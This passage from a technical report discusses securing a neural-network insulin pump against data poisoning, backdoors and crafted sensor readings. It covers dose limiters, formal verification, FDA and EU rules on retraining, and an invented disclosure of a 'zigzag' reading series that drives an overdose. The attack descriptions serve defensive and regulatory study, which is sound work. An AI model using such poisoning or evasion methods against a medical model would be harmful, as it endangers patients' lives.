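The rule is meant to keep insulin from lowering glucose below 80 mg/dL. Suppose the reading is 180, and the wearer received 1.5 extra units an hour ago and 0.5 units half an hour ago. Insulin on board is 1.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.78, or about 1.3 units. The rule allows 2.0 units in total, so the largest extra dose is 0.7 units. If a poisoned network output a dose of 4 units, the pump would deliver only 0.7, and glucose should level off near 80. Without the limiter, insulin on board would reach 5.3 units, more than enough to cause severe hypoglycaemia, which is sometimes fatal.

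Counting insulin on board also stops an attack that keeps each dose just under the maximum. With readings steady at 180 and no earlier insulin, a network that commanded 0.2 extra units every five minutes would reach the limit after about an hour, when the limiter would cut the thirteenth dose to 0.15 units.

A strict limiter withholds insulin that a wearer needs for a large meal until glucose has already risen. It also depends on an accurate glucose reading. If true glucose is 90 but the sensor reads 160, the rule permits up to 1.6 units, which is more than enough to cause a severe low. A fixed ceiling on insulin on board would reduce the harm, but a ceiling low enough to be safe at 90 would be too low for most meals.

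### Withheld insulin

A cap on doses can't protect against too little insulin, because a dose of zero is always below the cap. Suppose a wearer needs one unit of background insulin an hour and a poisoned network delivers half of that overnight. After six hours the wearer is three units short, and glucose that started at 120 mg/dL could reach 270. All 72 commands would have passed the limiter. If the network stopped insulin altogether, the wearer could develop ketoacidosis within hours.

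The pump cannot enforce a minimum dose at all times, because it has to stop insulin when glucose is low. It could instead switch to its preset rate and sound an alarm if readings stayed above 250 mg/dL for an hour while the network gave less than the background rate. An attacker could get around this by sending false low readings, and a rule that stops insulin at low glucose would then cut off insulin the patient may need. If the pump also sounded an alarm during long suspensions and asked for a finger-prick test, it would at least get a measurement that the attacker doesn't control.

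### Formal verification of small networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. For example, a toy network might calculate a dose by averaging the last two readings, subtracting 110 and multiplying the result by 0.002, with negative results set to zero. If both readings are 160 mg/dL but each could be wrong by up to 15 mg/dL, the average lies between 145 and 175 mg/dL, so the dose must lie between 0.07 and 0.13 units.

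A real network repeats this kind of step across many units, each of which outputs either zero or a positive number. Verification software calculates the ranges layer by layer. If the resulting range is too wide to be useful, the software splits the problem into cases according to which units output zero. A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) cases, but the ranges usually rule out most of them. Verification is therefore realistic for a network with a few thousand weights and much harder for a large one.

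The maker could write a list of properties once and check every release against it:

- With glucose below 80 mg/dL and falling, the network gives no insulin.
- If every reading rises by the same amount and nothing else changes, the dose does not fall.
- After an hour above 250 mg/dL with little insulin on board, the dose is at least the background rate.

The last property addresses withheld insulin, which a cap cannot prevent. A proof covers every input in the stated range, so it rules out any trigger in that range that would make the network break the rule, even one nobody has thought of. This is its main advantage over testing.

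A proof guarantees only the property it covers, though, so a backdoor could still produce doses that satisfy all three rules but are wrong for the wearer. A limit on one dose also guarantees little about glucose several hours later unless the proof includes a model of the patient, and false readings remain a problem. If the network adapts on the device, the maker would have to repeat the proof after each adjustment or prove the property for every adjustment the pump permits.

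### Running the new model silently

In silent running, the new network receives the same readings as the old one and calculates doses that the pump records but does not deliver. The maker compares the two sets of doses and investigates the largest differences. One day across all 40,000 pumps gives 11.5 million comparisons without exposing patients to the new doses, and some of these cover rare situations that no trial would have contained. The networks in trials are small enough that a pump could probably run two at once. Alternatively, the maker could run the new network on its own server, using readings uploaded from the pumps.

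Abtahi and colleagues suggest a related check for radiology AI, which they describe as unvalidated, in which doctors review cases where the current version disagrees with earlier ones. Either version may be wrong when they disagree, so the check only identifies cases to review. If an attacker had poisoned the data slowly over several quarters, the versions might agree and all be wrong.

The main limitation of silent running for a pump is that the new network's doses have no effect on the wearer. Suppose the new network would give 0.05 units less than the old one every five minutes. In silent running, the old network keeps glucose near the target, so the difference looks harmless. In actual use, the wearer would be 0.6 units short after an hour. The new network might respond to the rising glucose and make up the shortfall, but silent running can't show whether it would.

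The maker therefore still has to let the new network dose some people before sending the weights to everyone. If 400 wearers received the release first, they would need 75 days to reach 30,000 patient-days, most of the quarter.

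## Getting authorisation for later retraining

The maker of the example pump plans to release new weights every quarter, and each release could need new approval. In the United States, the maker can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the pump. If the FDA agrees, the maker can make the changes listed in the plan without seeking approval again. The EU's AI Act contains a similar rule, but the Medical Device Regulation may still require a notified body to approve each release.

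### When a change needs a new US submission

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. If a device was cleared through a 510(k), the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, such as pacemakers, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness normally needs a supplement to the approval. Manufacturers decide for themselves whether a change meets the threshold, and record smaller changes in their own quality systems.

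Retraining can alter every dose the example pump gives, so its maker could not easily argue that new weights don't need a new 510(k). The FDA aims to decide 510(k)s within 90 days, not counting the time a company spends answering questions. If the maker submitted a new release every quarter, each might still be under review when the next was ready.

### The three parts of a PCCP

The December 2022 law that created section 524B also gave the FDA express power to authorise PCCPs. A plan is optional and covers only changes that would otherwise need a submission. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes as long as it follows the plan's methods and the results meet the plan's limits.

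FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It replaced the December 2024 version, from which the detailed recommendations below are taken. The two versions appear to agree on the main points, since *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts, limits and kinds of example in the August version.

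The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends limiting these to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that stay within the device's intended use. They can include better performance from retraining, new sources of the same kind of input, and use in a subgroup of the original patients for whom the manufacturer had too few data. The manufacturer of the example pump could plan to make it work with a second model of glucose sensor, but probably could not plan to add people with type 2 diabetes if the FDA had authorised the pump only for type 1.

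The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. The FDA divides it into four subjects and suggests questions for each.

| Subject | General questions | Questions about security |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Where will new data come from, and how will the company keep test data away from developers? | What prevents someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to change the model's performance? |
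| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining? | None specifically |
| Performance evaluation | What are the measures, statistical tests and acceptance limits? | None specifically, though the FDA asks about known difficult cases |
| Update procedure | How will the update reach devices, and when will the company reverse it? | How will the company manage and test cybersecurity risks? |

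The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. If a version fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it has to record the result and withhold that version. The agency also asks how manufacturers keep developers from gradually learning about a test set they reuse, which is a particular problem with four releases a year.

The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others. It also covers how the changes affect the rest of the device, which for the pump would include the dose limiter and the battery.

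A manufacturer may decide not to make a planned change. If it departs from the plan in any other way, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seek to seize it or obtain a court injunction.

### Automatic updates and adaptation to one patient

Under FDA guidance, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can cover changes that software makes automatically, including continuous learning, as well as retraining at the manufacturer. It can also cover changes that differ between hospitals or patients. The manufacturer has to say which kind of change it plans, how often changes will occur and, for local changes, which conditions justify them.

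On-device adaptation in the example pump would be automatic and specific to one patient. The FDA says only that it will consider plans for such changes in light of the device's benefits and risks, and that setting boundaries on what can change may help. At a January 2025 webinar, FDA staff strongly encouraged companies to discuss automatic changes with the agency before submitting a plan.

None of the six examples in the FDA's guidance involves a model that retrains itself. The closest to an insulin pump is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its manufacturer retrains the model for a group of patients at particular sites, tests it against patient outcomes and releases it only at those sites. A healthcare provider enters the recommended settings, whereas the example pump delivers a dose without anyone checking it.

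A plan for on-device adaptation would probably have to limit doses rather than individual weights. For example, the maker could keep the released weights fixed and let the wearer's adjustments change any dose by at most 10%. Even this might not satisfy the FDA, since a 10% excess at every dose could add up overnight.

### A gap in the FDA's cybersecurity review

A release within an authorised plan needs no submission, so the plan determines what security tests the manufacturer must do. When a retraining does need a submission, a manufacturer following the FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance might provide surprisingly little security evidence.

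In section VII.D, the FDA divides changes to cyber devices into two groups. Changes that may affect cybersecurity, such as new connections or changes to encryption or the update process, call for the full set of security documents. Changes unlikely to affect it include new materials, new sterilisation methods and "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity".

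For a change in the second group, the manufacturer must still supply a full SBOM, but it can refer to its previous vulnerability plan and summarise any updates. Instead of providing the usual evidence of secure design, it can briefly state whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risk, and whether the manufacturer has fixed any such vulnerabilities since the last authorisation. Uncontrolled risk is the FDA's term for an unacceptable remaining risk of patient harm.

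Read literally, this covers new weights, because the retrained network has the same layers, runs on the same code and uses the same connections. Yet the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion as threats, and neither requires a change to the architecture or connections. Retraining can also make a network easier to fool while improving its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The maker of a poisoned release could truthfully report no known critical vulnerabilities if nobody had checked the weights for them.

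The passage should probably not be read so literally. The FDA says only that changes of this kind "in general" "could" include an algorithm change, which is not a firm exemption. The agency also intends to consider known cybersecurity concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer worried about poisoning can ask for more. And when the FDA reviews a PCCP, it can require security tests for every later release.

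These are reasonable defences, but they depend heavily on the reviewer. Reviewers can more easily raise a concern that appears in a public vulnerability database, and no database lists flaws in a company's private weights. The PCCP guidance only partly addresses this problem. Its data questions cover poisoning, but its cybersecurity question refers manufacturers to advice on managing vulnerabilities and installing updates securely. A company could answer all these questions without testing whether crafted glucose readings cause a larger overdose than they did before retraining.

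The word "architecture" is also ambiguous. In the cybersecurity guidance, it mainly means a system's components and connections, but in the PCCP guidance it also means the number of layers and units in a neural network. A maker that doubled the size of its network could therefore conclude either that it had changed the architecture or that it hadn't, depending on which meaning it used. The FDA could resolve most of these problems by stating that retraining on data collected after authorisation may affect cybersecurity. Until it does, the pump's maker should submit its poisoning and evasion tests even if the shorter set of documents seems to apply.

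### Changes to a certified device in the EU

The Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of a PCCP. For a class III device such as the example pump, the notified body must approve changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The manufacturer tells the notified body what it plans to change, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or a supplement to the existing certificate. New dosing weights could affect safety, so the manufacturer might need four approvals a year.

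Getting a separate review for each retraining could be slow. González and colleagues cite a July 2023 count in which only seven of 35 notified bodies offered audits within a year. The count is old, and a full audit takes more work than reviewing one change, but it shows why a company would not want to depend on a separate review every quarter.

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act expressly excludes changes fixed in advance and described in the technical file. Once the Act's rules apply to medical devices, planned quarterly retraining should therefore avoid a new assessment, even though the network is locked between releases.

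González and colleagues say the US and EU systems follow the same approach, in which a regulator reviews the planned changes once and the company then makes them without reapproval. This is broadly right for the AI Act but too optimistic for a certified medical device, because the device regulation's own rule on changes still applies alongside the AI Act.

The maker's best option is to include its US plan in the technical file and ask the notified body, before certification, which releases it will want to approve. One notified body might accept that a release within the tested limits has no effect on safety beyond what that body has already assessed. Another might reasonably disagree, since a new dosing network could always affect safety.

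### A plan for the example pump

The limits in this plan are invented, and a real manufacturer would have to justify its own limits clinically. The FDA asks manufacturers to set limits in advance but does not prescribe their values.

Under the plan, the maker may retrain the same network up to four times a year, starting from the same parent model and using data from the authorised group of patients and sensors. Staff approve each release, and every pump gets the same weights. The plan does not permit new inputs, changes to the dose limiter or on-device adaptation.

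**Data checks.** Before training, the maker must:

- accept data only from authenticated pumps, and record a hash of each dataset;
- limit each account to 0.01% of the training examples, four times the average share among 40,000 wearers;
- examine by hand any unusual pattern that comes from fewer than 20 accounts;
- have two people approve any deletion or relabelling.

The maker also sets aside 2,000 wearers and never trains on their data. They produce new test data every quarter, so developers can't gradually tune the network to a fixed test set. As with silent running, this data can't show how the new doses would have affected the wearer, so the maker relies mainly on closed-loop simulation for its acceptance limits.

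| Measure in simulation | Limit for a new release |
|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | No more than 0.5 percentage points below the previous release, or 1 point below the original |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | No more than 0.2 points above the original |
| Days that get worse | At most 1% of the days that the previous release kept entirely at 70–180 mg/dL go outside that range |
| Dangerous dosing failures | None in 30,000 simulated patient-days |

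Each age group must meet the first three limits separately. For time in range and time below 70, the limits apply to the less favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, so a release can't pass merely because the test was small. The release must also show a clear improvement in at least one measure, since installing any update carries some risk.

**Security tests.** Every release has to pass four tests:

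1. Verification software proves that the network meets the plan's dosing rules, such as giving no insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL and falling.
2. A new search for worst-case inputs finds no set of reading errors of up to 15 mg/dL that adds more than 0.05 units to a dose.
3. The maker divides the accounts into ten groups and trains ten extra networks, each without one group. It then runs all the networks on the full training data and investigates any dose that changes by more than 0.1 units when it leaves out a group.
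4. Pumps running each supported version of the firmware reject altered files, install the genuine one, sound their alarms correctly afterwards and can return to the old weights.

The third test could reveal a backdoor planted through a single account, because the training data contain the trigger and one of the ten networks never learned it. The test would work less well if an attacker spread the false data across all ten groups. Training ten extra copies would take a lot of computation for a large model but little for a network with a few thousand weights.

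**Stopping conditions.** If a release fails any test, wearers stay on the existing network. If it passes, 400 wearers use it for 25 days and then another 4,000 use it for five days, which gives 30,000 patient-days in a month. The maker stops the rollout and restores the old weights if:

- the network causes one dangerous dosing failure;
- time below 70 mg/dL is more than 0.5 points higher than among wearers still on the old release;
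- staff find signs that someone tampered with the training data.

The second stage still carries some risk. Even if the first 10,000 days pass without a failure, the true rate could be high enough to cause about six failures among the 4,000 wearers over five days. A slower rollout would expose fewer people but could take most of the quarter.

At the 2025 webinar, an FDA official said that testing under a PCCP may need the FDA permission required for higher-risk clinical trials, depending on the case, but that a change needing such permission would probably be too significant for a PCCP. The agency might therefore reject the plan if it considered the first 400 wearers in the staged release to be trial participants. The maker should complete its acceptance tests before anyone wears the release and treat the stages as monitoring. The greatest uncertainty in the plan is whether the FDA would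 accept simulation as the main evidence for a dosing network, and the maker should ask the agency before submitting the plan.

The plan should also let the maker add tests and tighten limits, but never remove tests or loosen limits. Changes to an authorised PCCP generally need a new submission, so without this clause the maker might keep using old security tests after researchers discover a new attack.

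### Two releases under the plan

For release 2027.3, due on 1 September 2027, the maker trains the network on data from April to June and changes nothing else. Simulated time in range is 0.6 points higher than with the previous release (confidence interval 0.2 to 1.0), and the release passes every other test.

The maker can send this release to US wearers without a submission. It records the results in its quality system, updates the SBOM and tells users what changed. Brown and Szewczyk note that a new version also needs a new unique device identifier, the code that regulators and hospitals use to identify a device. In the EU, the maker informs the notified body, which may still want to approve the release.

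Before release 2027.4, the contractor that labels sensor faults goes out of business, and the maker replaces it with a program that labels them automatically. The network, its inputs and its connections are unchanged, and the new release passes every test. But the authorised plan specifies that people label the faults, so it does not cover this release.

In a similar case, one of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of the ventilator software has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the correct answer) from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. The pump's maker would very likely need one too, even though it changed only how it prepared the data.

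Read literally, section VII.D could allow that submission to contain less security evidence than the maker had to produce for release 2027.3. That would be a problem because an attacker who altered the labelling program could hide false readings from the maker. The maker should include the full test results and explain how it protects the program. To keep using a plan for later releases, it must also resubmit the PCCP with the new labelling method added. The FDA does not intend to review the earlier authorised changes again, but it wants a summary of them.

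| Question | Release 2027.3: new data only | Release 2027.4: new labelling method |
|---|---|---|
| New US submission? | No | Very likely |
| US security evidence | Every test in the plan, kept in the maker's records | Possibly the reduced set, unless the reviewer asks for more |
| EU device regulation | Maker informs the notified body, which may have to approve the release | Notified body assesses the change |
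| AI Act, if the same change came after its rules apply | Not a substantial modification | Substantial modification if it affects compliance |

The last answer would depend on the facts. The AI Act sets requirements for training data quality, so a new labelling method could affect compliance even if the network's doses hardly changed.

### How many devices have a PCCP

PCCPs are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, four were in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*, citing Innolitics, gives a figure of 10.2% of new clearances by 2025. The two figures may cover different sets of devices, so they do not show that use fell.

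No published count appears to cover the FDA's whole list of AI devices, which had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026 according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*. The 2024 count does not show whether any of the 28 devices controls a dose. Since no company appears to sell an insulin system that uses a neural network to set doses, there is probably no authorised plan for retraining such a network. A conventional insulin controller could have a PCCP for another purpose, such as adding compatible sensors.

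Companies have begun to use their plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Under the authorised plan, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version did not perform worse for particular subgroups.

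This is a useful model for the pump's acceptance limits. However, a diagnostic program is easier to test than an insulin controller, because developers can run the old and retrained versions on the same patient records and compare the answers.

### Arguments for and against pre-authorised change

Supporters of PCCPs argue that companies update their models too rarely. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI devices did not use the plans between 2023 and 2025, and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve performance. The argument has some force for the example pump, because waiting months for permission to retrain could harm wearers if the network's performance drifted. A plan also commits the company to limits before it sees the results, so it can't choose easier ones afterwards.

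The main objection is that the FDA reviews the retraining method but never sees most of the resulting models. The manufacturer trains the network, runs the tests and decides whether it passes, while under pressure to release an update each quarter. The tests are also based on the attacks known when the manufacturer wrote the plan.

Developers increasingly use one language model as a "judge" to score another's answers, and may choose updates by those scores. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI suggests retesting modified devices on benchmarks and extends its expectations of independence to AI judges. But the agency does not say what evidence it would need for a change that a judge selected. The article proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of each such change under the PCCP's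 modification protocol. It acknowledges that the proposal needs testing and that 19 of its 66 references are preprints.

The example pump has no language model, but its maker could make the same mistake by using one simulator both to choose the best network and to approve it. A network could then do well by exploiting errors in the simulator. The maker could write into the plan a requirement that an outside laboratory run the final tests with its own simulator and test data. This would add cost and perhaps a few weeks to each release, but would answer much of the objection without requiring a new FDA submission every quarter.

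Pre-authorisation is much harder to justify when the network adapts on the device itself. Neither the maker nor an outside laboratory could test a new version before it began dosing the wearer, so the plan's limits would have to cover every version a pump could produce.

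## Disclosing and fixing a flaw found after sale

In this invented case, a security researcher emails the maker of the example pump on 1 October 2027. She has found a series of glucose readings that makes the network give too much insulin without exceeding the dose limiter's maximum. The maker has to decide how dangerous the flaw is, whom to tell and how to fix it, and FDA guidance sets 30-day and 60-day limits for some of those steps. An engineer can often rewrite a faulty line of code in that time, but retraining and testing a network may take longer.

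### The researcher's report

The researcher tested a pump on a bench, using a sensor whose software she had altered. The sensor's readings zigzagged for an hour and ended at 140 mg/dL, always within 30 mg/dL of the true value of 110. After a steady reading of 140, the network would give about 0.6 extra units, which would lower glucose from 110 to 80. After the zigzag, the network's dose was far larger, and the limiter capped it at (140 − 80)/50, or 1.2 units. That dose would lower glucose to about 50 mg/dL, which is low enough to cause confusion. The maker's own search for worst-case inputs covered errors of only up to 15 mg/dL, so it missed this series.

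The maker should first acknowledge the researcher's report, as FDA recommends in its 2016 guidance on devices already on sale. The maker and the researcher then usually agree on an embargo, during which the researcher publishes nothing while the maker works on a fix. In its 2026 guidance, FDA suggests that disclosure procedures could also cover flaws that suppliers or the maker discover, so the maker should follow the same steps if its own staff find a flaw.

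*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. The policies that did exist covered flaws in models less consistently than other flaws. US law requires a pump maker to have a disclosure plan, but a plan written for ordinary software may leave a researcher unsure whether the company wants to hear about strange doses. The maker should state that it wants these reports.

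*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that several participants in a workshop thought organisations have a strong incentive not to disclose flaws in AI, or even look for them, because these flaws attract so much attention.

Next, the maker runs the zigzag through every release still in use.

| Release | Pumps running it | Extra insulin after the zigzag | Glucose afterwards |
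|---|---|---|---|
| 2027.3 | 31,000 | 1.2 units | 50 mg/dL |
| 2027.2 | 7,000 | 1.2 units | 50 mg/dL |
| 2027.1 | 2,000 | 0.9 units | 65 mg/dL |

It also searches three months of logs and finds nine similar series, apparently from failing sensors. None of the nine wearers reported an injury.

### Whether the flaw gets a public identifier

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number, so that companies, hospitals and researchers know they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, often to flaws in their own products.

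The current criteria are in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a condition that allows a breach of a stated or implied security policy. Several of the rules bear on the pump:

- An assigner may not refuse or grant a number solely because the product uses AI.
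- A physical attack does not normally count, unless the product has a feature or makes a claim that is meant to resist it.
- If the supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other assigners should agree.
- An assigner should issue a number if the flaw could cause significant harm or if people outside the company need to act.
- If the case remains unclear after a reasonable effort, the assigner should issue the number.

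The second rule is the main obstacle. If an attacker had to handle the wearer's sensor, the maker could call the attack physical. But the researcher changed only the sensor's software, and someone might be able to do that by radio. The harm could be serious and wearers need to install a fix, so the pump should probably get a number.

Assigners have rarely applied these criteria to models. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* reports that in September 2022 its authors knew of only one CVE entry for a flaw in a machine-learning model. That flaw let an attacker copy the model behind Proofpoint's email filter and use the copy to get spam past the filter. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 and classed about 670 (0.52%) as attacks on AI itself. Twice as many were conventional flaws in the software used to build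 or run AI. A system of AI agents did the sorting, so the counts are approximate.

The low numbers partly reflect a dispute about whether to assign such flaws to AI models or to the applications that use them. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model fooled by crafted inputs is still working as its developers trained it, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit those inputs. Nearly all models can be fooled this way, so giving each one a CVE number would not provide users with information they could act on. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for deliberately poisoned models, because the altered weights are a specific file that users can identify and remove. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has an interest in where flaws are assigned. However, a CVE working group also took the view that most problems arise in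 applications, although an earlier survey on the subject produced mixed results, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025).

One CERT/CC note treats the whole method of training networks by gradient descent (adjusting the weights in small steps) as vulnerable, because an attacker who can influence a model's inputs can force it to make mistakes. That may be true, but a pump maker cannot patch a training method. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) explains that CVE numbers are most closely tied to particular products, while CERT/CC's notes can also describe problems outside the CVE system.

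The dispute matters less for the pump than for a model sold on its own. Even under NVIDIA's argument, the pump is the application that failed to limit a crafted input, so the CVE number would be assigned to the pump. The CVE entry could list the affected releases of the model weights as versions.

The maker's legal duties do not depend on the number. FDA's 2016 definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness in a system or its implementation that a threat could exploit. FDA also counts accidental triggering as an exploit, which would include the nine failing sensors.

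### Controlled or uncontrolled risk

Under the 2016 guidance, the manufacturer has to classify the risk from each vulnerability as controlled if the remaining chance of patient harm is acceptably low, and uncontrolled if it is not. The manufacturer judges this by how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt, on a scale from inconvenience to death.

FDA recommends rating exploitability with a scoring system, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS considers, for example, whether an attacker can work remotely and how complex the attack is. The zigzag would score fairly low because an attacker must first control the sensor. But the score doesn't measure how often a failing sensor produces the same readings by chance, so the maker has to add that from its logs.

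Whether a flaw's risk is controlled can depend on the rest of the design. FDA describes two devices with the same unused communication port left open. The risk is controlled in the first because another design feature stops an outsider from loading firmware remotely, but uncontrolled in the second, which lacks that protection. The pump's limiter could provide similar protection, but its present setting allows glucose to fall to 50 mg/dL, so the maker should class the risk as uncontrolled for releases 2027.2 and 2027.3. The maker could argue that 65 mg/dL is acceptable for 2027.1, though treating the releases differently would complicate the fix for little benefit.

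A correction made to reduce a risk to health normally has to be reported to the FDA in writing within 10 working days, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes. For an uncontrolled cybersecurity risk, the agency does not intend to enforce that requirement if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

1. It knows of no serious injuries or deaths linked to the vulnerability.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells users, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan for the fix.
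3. Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, validates the change and distributes the fix.
4. It takes an active part in an information sharing and analysis organisation (ISAO), through which companies exchange details of threats, and gives the ISAO its notices to customers.

The 60-day limit is therefore a condition for skipping a report, not a legal deadline for the fix. FDA separately expects manufacturers to deal with uncontrolled risks as quickly as possible and may take action over a device left unfixed. The stricter January 2016 draft allowed 30 days for both the notice and the changes or other protections that would make the risk acceptable, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance on Postmarket Cybersecurity for Medical Devices*.

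If a maker relies on the exemption and misses day 60, its report may already be weeks overdue. A maker that already expects to miss that deadline should report at the start.

### Reporting deadlines in the US and EU

The EU has no equivalent of the four conditions, so a manufacturer cannot avoid reporting there by fixing a flaw quickly. Its device regulation sets separate deadlines for serious incidents and for corrective actions. The US injury and malfunction deadlines below come from 21 CFR 803. All deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, except those for corrective actions.

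| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 10 days if unanticipated, otherwise 15 |
| Malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again | 30 days | 15 days |
| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm | 2 days |
| Corrective action to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days after starting, unless the four conditions apply | Before starting, unless the action is urgent |

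The researcher's bench test may not count as an incident in the EU, because nobody was wearing the pump. But in the nine cases in the logs, pumps gave their wearers too much insulin, and the EU definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to death or serious harm. The maker should assume that the 15 days began when it found those cases. In the US, the cases could also be reportable malfunctions, and a report made under 21 CFR 803 would replace the separate report of the correction.

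The maker must also report the planned fix to EU authorities and send users a safety notice. Unless the matter is urgent, it must first give the authority a draft of the notice to comment on. These duties apply even if the maker starts the correction in the United States, as long as it sells the same pump in the EU and the problem is not confined to US pumps.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which would cover the company's recipe app but not the pump, has faster deadlines. The company would first have to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw.

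### The two patch duties and retraining

Section 524B(b)(2) requires the maker to supply patches for "known unacceptable" vulnerabilities on a reasonably justified regular cycle. For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, the maker must supply patches as soon as possible, outside that cycle. The section does not set a 60-day limit.

In its 2026 guidance, FDA includes flaws whose risk is controlled in the first category, even though "controlled" means that the risk to patients is acceptable. A patch in this category might only keep a component on a version that its supplier still supports. FDA accepts that the patch cycle can be longer for a thermometer than for a surgical robot, but it warns that attackers may use a low-risk device to reach other devices.

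The zigzag flaw falls under the second duty, and the maker has to decide whether new weights would satisfy it. FDA considers a patch to be an action that "modifies device code to address a cyber risk", so new weights count as a patch only if they change device code and the change addresses a cyber risk.

Ordinary quarterly retraining fails the second part because its purpose is better dosing, so the manufacturer cannot present its four releases a year as its patch cycle. Retraining the network to resist the zigzag would pass the second part, but a weights file is not obviously code. One reason to count it as code is that FDA treats stored data as software when deciding which devices the law covers. Another is that if new weights could never be a patch, a manufacturer could fully repair a dangerous model without legally having supplied a patch. FDA would probably accept new weights as a patch,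 though it has not said so.

The maker can avoid the question by changing the limiter or adding a filter, since both are code. If that change makes the risk acceptable, the maker no longer has to release the retrained network "as soon as possible" and can instead test it fully and release it on the regular cycle.

### Four remedies compared

The maker has four realistic ways to stop the overdose.

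| Remedy | Speed | Certainty | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter that rejects zigzag readings | Weeks | Stops the reported series, but perhaps not a variation | Rejects some genuine readings |
| Tighter dose limiter | Weeks | Works for any series with errors of up to 30 mg/dL | Less insulin after meals |
| Fallback to a fixed programme | Days | Removes the network from dosing | Wearers lose automatic control |
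| Retraining | Months | Unknown until tested | May change every dose |

A filter could have a large effect on ordinary use even if it rarely made mistakes. If it wrongly rejected one reading in 10,000, it would do so about 1,150 times a day across all the pumps, or once every five weeks for each wearer. An attacker might also find a slightly different series of readings that passes the filter. Under the CVE rules, getting past an inherently imperfect detector is not normally a vulnerability in itself, so the new series might not get its own CVE number.

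The tighter limiter needs one change to the rule, from 80 to 110:

largest extra dose = (G − 110)/50 − insulin on board

At a reading of 140, the pump can now give only 0.6 units, and true glucose falls from 110 to 80. In any other series, too, the extra insulin can never be enough to bring the reading below 110, so true glucose stays at 80 or above if the sensor reads at most 30 too high. This assumes, as before, that one unit lowers the wearer's glucose by 50. The wearer will spend more time with high glucose after meals, however, because when glucose really is 140 and rising, the new rule allows only 0.6 units at once, compared with 1.2 under the old rule.

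A fixed programme is the preset delivery rate the pump already uses when it loses the sensor signal. The maker could switch every pump to it within days, but wearers would have to calculate meal doses themselves, and some may not have done so for years. If the switch caused one extra episode of severe low blood sugar per 2,000 wearers each day, there would be 20 a day, far more than the nine overdoses found in three months of logs. FDA advises that a protection should not introduce more risk than the original vulnerability. The fixed programme makes sense as an option for worried wearers, or for everyone if attacks begin.

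Retraining is the only remedy that might correct the network's response to zigzag readings without worsening its performance at meals. The maker would add such readings, paired with safe doses, to the training data. But the new network could have a different weakness or respond too slowly to food.

The change control plan described earlier allows retraining only on data from wearers and rules out any change to the limiter, so the two best remedies, adding crafted readings to the training data and tightening the limiter, could both need a new submission. FDA does not usually review routine security patches before release, but it does require a 510(k) for a fix that significantly changes the device. Its 90-day target for deciding one is already longer than 60 days. A better plan would allow both remedies but never let the maker loosen the limiter.

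### A 60-day timetable

The durations below are invented, and they assume that the maker has such a plan. Day 0 is the day the report arrives.

| Stage | Retrained network | Tighter limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | Days 1–5 | Days 1–5 |
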